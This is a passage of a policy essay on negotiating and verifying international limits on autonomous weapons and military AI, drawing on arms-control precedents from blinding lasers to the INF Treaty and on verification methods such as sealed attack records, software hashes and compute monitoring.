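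About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led the push for a treaty. They wanted to negotiate it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting.

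The American and Russian objections differed. The United States preferred voluntary norms. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and cited its earlier paper saying that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia's objections to the rules of procedure also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, The Science Diplomat reported that month.

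Existing law does forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that cannot distinguish them from soldiers, whatever the weapon. Supporters of a treaty reply that this law was written without automated targeting in mind. Russia's argument has another weakness in a nuclear crisis, because the swarm could comply fully with humanitarian law and still destroy an early-warning radar.

Two days before the decision, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Agreement in Geneva took most of the night because a single verb might have led to obligations, while the three leaders could agree readily on a declaration that did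 not bind them.

The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down", while Thöni defended it as a real result for a divided world. The decision commits the United States and Russia to two more years of drafting, though either can block the outcome. Some observers therefore want a new process outside the CCW. States that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines negotiated outside it and concluded a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could pressure governments that stay out, but it would not limit the forces most likely to face each other in a nuclear crisis.

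### Why states banned blinding lasers

In October 1995, the CCW parties adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, before most armies had such weapons. The protocol came into force in 1998, and the United States, China and Russia all joined it.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea of banning blinding lasers in the 1980s, and the Red Cross then gathered medical evidence on what such weapons would do. The United States at first opposed a ban. It was developing several laser weapons, including one that a soldier could mount on a rifle. In 1995 a Chinese company offered for sale a portable laser that could damage eyes at long range. The Pentagon changed its policy that September, a few weeks before the final negotiations, and cancelled the rifle-mounted laser in October.

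Armed forces had little to lose from a ban on blinding lasers, because a soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. Officers also worried about what cheap blinding weapons would do to their own pilots and troops. Negotiators made sure the protocol allowed the lasers that armies valued, including range finders, devices that guide bombs, and lasers used against optical equipment, even if these sometimes blind a person by accident. The protocol bans using or transferring the forbidden weapons, but not developing or storing them.

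The ban on blinding lasers depends on what a weapon's designers intended. That test worked well enough, though it sounds difficult to apply, because a laser meant to destroy eyesight usually differs from a range finder in power, aiming and instructions for use. The ban does not cover a good deal of harmful conduct, including temporary dazzling. In 2018 the Pentagon said that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied.

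Public revulsion also mattered. Many people find permanent blinding especially cruel, even compared with killing, and campaigners could describe armies of blinded veterans returning home. But no nuclear power has accepted a ban on nuclear weapons, despite public revulsion at them. Revulsion seems to work best against weapons that militaries can do without. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth make a similar argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), where they weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horror and ask whether states can clearly define what a ban would cover.

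A weapon that has little military value now may become useful later. In 1899 states agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons, at a time when aircraft could carry little and were inaccurate. When states tried to renew the ban in 1907, several major powers declined, and bombing from the air became routine in the First World War. The ban on blinding lasers has lasted longer, but nobody can tell how much of that is due to the treaty, because few armies have shown much interest in the weapon since.

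Autonomous weapons are harder to limit than blinding lasers because they have more military value. Jamming in Ukraine has greatly increased the usefulness of drones that can complete an attack without a radio link. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said he wanted to be able to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay a Chinese invasion. A government that expects drones to help deter a war will not easily accept limits on what they may do after losing contact.

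It is hard to draw a line between remotely piloted and autonomous drones, since a software update can turn one into the other. People feel much more revulsion at machines that choose people to kill than at machines that destroy radars, although destroying radars may matter more in a crisis between nuclear powers.

A ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people therefore has the best chance of following the precedent of the ban on blinding lasers. It would still be harder to achieve than the laser ban, because infantry are a major target in Ukraine and equipment such as trucks usually has people in it. Limits that would help prevent nuclear escalation, such as keeping autonomous weapons away from early-warning radars, would have to appeal to governments' self-interest, because few voters will campaign to protect an enemy's radar.

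### Military programmes under way

The Pentagon is meanwhile setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone efforts together. It aims for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo of 30 November 2026 reported by DefenseScoop. The Geneva experts will still have more than a year of drafting left at that point.

A new command does not by itself make weapons more autonomous, and American plans have fallen short before. The Replicator programme, which the Pentagon announced in August 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of autonomous systems within two years but delivered hundreds. Putting the programmes under one commander could make limits easier to apply, because one organisation could set common rules on target lists, time limits and what weapons do when they lose contact with their operators.

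China showed large underwater drones and uncrewed combat aircraft at its military parade in September 2025, though a parade cannot show how autonomous they are. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose its own targets. Ukraine's interest in how others see Russian weapons could bias this claim, but Ukraine also has wreckage from the drones to examine.

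None of these programmes would clearly violate the Shenzhen understanding, because a person could still order every operation. The two governments could make the understanding more demanding by agreeing what their drones must do when the radio link fails, which each will have to program into its own software anyway. A drone that returns or disarms itself after losing contact would be safer for both sides in a crisis, but an enemy could more easily stop it with a jammer.

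## Whether limits on military AI could be verified

A state cannot easily check a rival's promise about what its drones will do when their radio links fail, because it cannot see the software that controls them. An armed drone that waits for an operator's approval can look the same as one that attacks on its own. Scharre and Lamberth add that a state could pass an inspection and then update its software. Missile silos are easier to check. They take months to build and stay in place, so analysts can count them in satellite photographs.

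Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, proposed a practical test for verification, which Matthew Mittelsteadt quotes in *AI Verification* (2021). One side must be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". A state usually needs years to gain much from breaking a limit on missiles, but it might need only one night if the limit is on software.

### The transparency-security trade-off

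Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons when limits would save both sides money. Part of the answer is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. A state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere, but they would then learn enough to expose it to attack. An agreement therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to catch cheating without making the inspected state vulnerable, and for many weapons no level of inspection does both.

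In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors who were looking for weapons of mass destruction. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it still had reason to keep inspectors out, because the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein and inspections of his palaces would have shown how his guards protected him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

In a simplified form of Coe and Vaynman's model, a state keeps an agreement if:

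[p + d(1 − p)] × V ≥ p × G − c

Here p is the chance that secret arming succeeds before the next check, and d is the chance that monitors catch an attempt that has not yet succeeded. V is what the state loses if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains from the new weapons, and c is the cost of cheating.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state values an agreement at 10 and would gain 30 by cheating successfully. It loses the value of the agreement if it is caught or if the cheating succeeds. A secret missile programme costs 0.5 and has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding between checks, and monitors catch half of the unfinished attempts. The expected loss from cheating is 5.25 and the expected gain, after costs, is 1, so the state complies. Now suppose that a software change costs almost nothing and has a 90 per cent chance of working before the next check. The expected gain is 27,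 while the expected loss cannot exceed 10 even if the monitors miss nothing. Better inspection would therefore not be enough to make the state comply. It would comply only if the change took longer or gained it much less.

The model also assumes that a rival learns at once when arming has succeeded, because a newly armed state wants to show its strength. But a state may prefer to hide an autonomous mode until using it, which would make cheating on software limits even more tempting.

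The trade-off between verification and secrecy is extremely severe for AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). An inspector who learned how warning software weighs radar against infrared data would also learn how to deceive the software. The code of an autonomous weapon is nearly as sensitive, since it shows which shapes the weapon recognises and therefore which decoys would fool it.

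Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and the United States reportedly used UN inspection teams in Iraq to spy.

### Missiles, warheads and germs

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) led in 1972 to an agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Neither side allowed inspectors in. Each counted the other's launchers by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or deliberately hide launchers from them. Talks on a similar freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites.

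Satellites could not see how many warheads each missile carried, and the United States and the Soviet Union each added thousands of warheads without breaking SALT I's limit on launchers. SALT II, which they signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, addressed this with a counting rule. Once a state had tested a type of missile with several independently targeted warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. Governments could similarly count every drone of a type as autonomous once one had attacked without an operator in a test. But radars could watch warheads separate during a missile test, whereas a test of drone software may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

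The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites alone could not verify the ban. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty gave inspectors access to listed sites and let each side monitor the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

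The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked very similar to the permitted SS-25, but it carried three warheads instead of one. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the missile, which did not reveal how the warhead worked. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* contrasts this case with AI, where no physical measurement can tell whether a system will behave dangerously, and methods for interpreting the inside of a neural network do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

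The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 1991. Inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then expanded its secret programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to the programme in 1992.

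Inspecting for biological weapons is difficult because, as War on the Rocks puts it, a fermenter may produce "beer, vaccines, or biological agents". Talks on an inspection system collapsed in 2001, partly over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. *Dual Use Deception*, by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, attributes such failures to how hard it is for outsiders to tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is built into the civilian economy. Limits on military AI would be hard to verify for both reasons.

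| Limit on AI | Closest precedent | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Size of large data centres | SALT: big, fixed sites that satellites can find | A satellite cannot see what the chips are computing |
| Human approval of drone attacks | INF: permitted and banned versions look alike | There is no equivalent of the neutron measurement |
| Human control in NC3 | Biological weapons: small, hidden and mixed with legitimate work | A state may gain little by cheating |
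| No autonomous cyberattacks on NC3 | Biological weapons: the same skills serve defence and attack | The victim may detect an attack but not who sent it or whether a person ordered it |

### Watching conduct instead of code

Rules for uncrewed ships and aircraft regulate conduct that a rival can see in peacetime, but conduct in war is weaker evidence of compliance. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann, 2024) lists two clues that weapons may be attacking without human approval: they react faster than a person could, or a swarm splits into more groups than its operators could control.

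Suppose 40 drones hit 40 separate targets within 30 seconds, and each approval takes 10 seconds. One operator could approve three attacks in that time, so the attacker would need at least 14 operators. An observer who knew that the ship controlling the drones had only five consoles would have good reason to suspect that people had not approved every attack. But the attacker could say that its operators had approved all the targets beforehand, or could program a delay into the drones to make them look slower.

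A disputed case from Libya shows how hard it is to prove from a weapon's use whether it acted autonomously. According to Lawfare, a UN report of March 2021 alleged that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating soldiers. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used it this way, though he accepted that Turkish systems could do it.

States could also limit features they can see. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that governments worried about swarms of small drones that kill people could ban all such drones if they are armed, whatever their software. Altmann agrees that a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be the easiest to check, since inspectors can look for guns and bomb racks. He thinks it is too late for such a ban because about 40 countries already have armed drones and will not give them up soon.

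None of this works for nuclear command. Outsiders can see bombers disperse, but not whether a program recommended it.

### Inspecting crews and procedures

Inspectors could instead examine how people operate the weapons, which would expose little code. At a missile base or a drone control station, they could count the consoles, compare duty rosters with the number of weapons, read the procedures and watch an exercise. Nuclear warning offers a partial precedent. Around New Year 2000, when the United States and Russia both feared computer faults, Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary centre in Colorado and watched missile-warning data. The Americans did not have to show them how the warning system produced the data.

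Visiting inspectors can confirm that a crew exists and that the normal procedure needs its approval. They cannot rule out a second, automatic route to launch, because the host could disconnect one for the day, and they cannot tell to what extent software has filtered the information the crew relies on.

People who work with a system know more about it than visiting inspectors do. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend interviewing staff and giving them protected ways to report violations, which need little new technology. These methods are less likely to work when few people know about the cheating or when those people are loyal to their government. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden for well over a decade despite its size, and a secret change to launch software might need only a small team. Reporting would also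 be dangerous under governments that punish dissent.

Inspectors would also need an agreed definition of human control, and SIPRI found that states still lacked one. Without a definition, inspectors could check whether two officers must turn keys, but not whether human control is "meaningful".

### Sealed records of each attack

Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that an armed drone cannot attack autonomously. He and the physicist Mark Gubrud have therefore proposed checking afterwards whether a person controlled each attack. The method uses a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. The check would work like this:

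1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. The drone records when it fired.
2. Computers calculate a hash of each record, with the time, and store it in a sealed device. The station also sends its hash to the drone, which shows that the two were in contact.
3. An international organisation collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
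4. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of them, either at random or because of a suspicion. It recalculates the hashes and checks that they match.

This reduces the transparency-security trade-off, because the hashes reveal nothing useful and the state releases its records only after their military value has faded. Armed forces already record most remotely controlled attacks, so Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible.

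Matching hashes would show that nobody had altered a record since the attack, but not that the operator had time to think or that the recorded scene was genuine. A state could also keep some drones without recorders and leave their attacks out of its records. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, would therefore add routine inspections of factories and bases, along with ordinary intelligence work. Altmann says researchers still need to study ways of cheating and to test the equipment.

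Because of the delay, the method fails Nitze's test in a crisis. If a drone destroyed a government's radar, the government would have to wait six months for the record showing whether the attack had been ordered. The method could still deter cheating in a long war or help settle a dispute after a small clash.

### Fingerprints of software

A hash can also identify a program, so before deploying a drone, a state could give its rival the hash of the approved software without showing the code. Inspectors would later choose drones at random and check that the installed software had the same hash. If 5 per cent of a large fleet carried different software, checking 60 drones would give inspectors about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

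This calculation assumes that the state cannot reload the approved version before the inspectors arrive, so the inspectors would have to come at short notice or seal the drones between visits. It also assumes that each drone reports the hash of the software it is actually running. A state could instead program a drone to store the approved hash and display it on request.

To prevent this, engineers would need a tamper-resistant chip that measures the software itself and that both sides trust. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes such hardware, which states could use to prove that their drones require a human in the loop. But each state would worry that the other had hidden a flaw in the chip or could use it to disable its drones.

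Even a perfect check shows only that the software has not changed. Someone trusted by both sides would have to examine the code or test it thoroughly to confirm whether the approved version waits for human approval. Every update would also produce a new hash, and armed forces facing jamming want to update their drones often.

### Monitoring large computing clusters

Most recent research on verification concerns the data centres where companies train and run the most powerful AI models. Baker and colleagues consider rules on the use of thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that the state had described the work accurately and had no undeclared data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest three technical approaches in addition to interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between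 chips, and sensors that check electricity use against the declared work.

They conclude that methods relying on people could provide some assurance fairly soon, but that states could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such inspections as usable now, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

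Two proposals from 2026 are meant to make the checks less intrusive. One, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors could record fingerprints of everything that enters or leaves without relying on a processor that both sides trust.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a way to locate chips by timing their replies to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Someone trying to cheat could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but could not make it seem closer. The paper presents export controls as a place to test such methods before a wider agreement depends on them.

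These methods could support a limit on training models that are very good at cyberattacks, but they would do little about most of the military AI that could start an unintended war. A drone can recognise a radar with one small chip, and a program that filters warning data may need only a modest server. Data centres are the part of AI most like missile silos, but counting them would not show who controls a weapon.

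### The dispute over unverified pledges

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

Herbert Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, argues that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable" and that states should not rely on one. He proposes that each state restrain itself instead, for example by preferring uses of AI where people have time to check the output and where mistakes do little harm.

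The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, adds that the United States tends to keep complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped, and avoids confronting those opponents for fear of damaging the arms control process. An unverified pledge could then restrain only the honest side. Coe and Vaynman's work gives this objection some support, since rivals can monitor an open society more easily than a closed one. Journalists and Congress might expose an American violation, but a Chinese or Russian one could stay secret.

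Supporters reply that a pledge can change behaviour without inspectors. If a government requires a person to approve every nuclear launch, engineers design consoles and communications for that person, officers train on them, and contractors build to the same requirement. A later leader who wanted to automate the launch would have to change all of this. The argument is plausible, but the United States already had such a rule before Presidents Biden and Xi made their 2024 promise, and no public evidence shows that the promise has changed Chinese training or procurement.

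Pledges may also shape what rivals expect of each other. A speaker on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* would not call the 2024 statement an agreement, but thought it showed that both countries had the same intent. When a rival does something strange, the statement could make an officer slightly less likely to suspect that a machine was responsible, though relying on it would be dangerous.

The value of an unverified pledge depends on how much a state could gain by breaking it. Armies have had little use for blinding lasers, and the ban on them has held without inspections. The Soviet Union violated the ban on biological weapons because it thought them valuable and suspected the United States of keeping its own programme. Most leaders have little to gain from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons, because they would lose control of their arsenal. An honest government would also give up little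 by pledging not to do this, since a rival's automated launch system would endanger it just as much whether or not it had signed.

A leader who fears a surprise attack has more to gain from automating nuclear retaliation, as the Soviet interest in a fully automatic "dead hand" showed. A promise not to let AI attack a rival's warning network is even weaker than a promise not to automate retaliation, because such an attack could help win a war.

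The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* argues that nothing holds governments to account for the existing pledges. It proposes a formal commitment and technical talks on "firebreaks", automated measures that would interrupt an escalation. An article in Breaking Defense (2025) proposes that Trump and Xi tell their governments to work out how to carry out and verify the nuclear pledge. Neither government has announced such work.

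### Limits that look checkable now

Governments could already check limits on things that outsiders can see or measure, such as how close a drone boat comes to a warship, or whether large armed drones enter a closed area. They could also partly check a promise not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. In July 1989 American scientists aboard a Soviet cruiser detected a nuclear warhead through the missile's launch tube. Inspectors could use similar instruments on a drone in port, but they would have to find a drone at sea before they could check it.

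Inspectors could also visit declared data centres, count the chips and interview the staff. An undeclared site large enough to train a leading model would be hard to hide completely because it would need a great deal of electricity and cooling, but its owner could claim that it did ordinary commercial work.

Sealed attack records are close to usable because they mostly need existing technology. Two governments could begin with exercises, where the records would be less sensitive and each side could try to cheat. Perry World House notes that testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than secret military programmes. The United States and China could agree on how to test that a drone stops when it loses contact, and demonstrate the test to each other. However, neither would know whether the drones it saw used the same software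 as the rest of the other side's fleet.

No existing method can confirm that a drone has no hidden autonomous mode, that AI does not filter what a president sees, or that a nuclear command system cannot launch weapons automatically. For these limits, a government has to rely on intelligence and its rival's self-interest, and should keep its own forces secure enough to survive even if the rival cheats.
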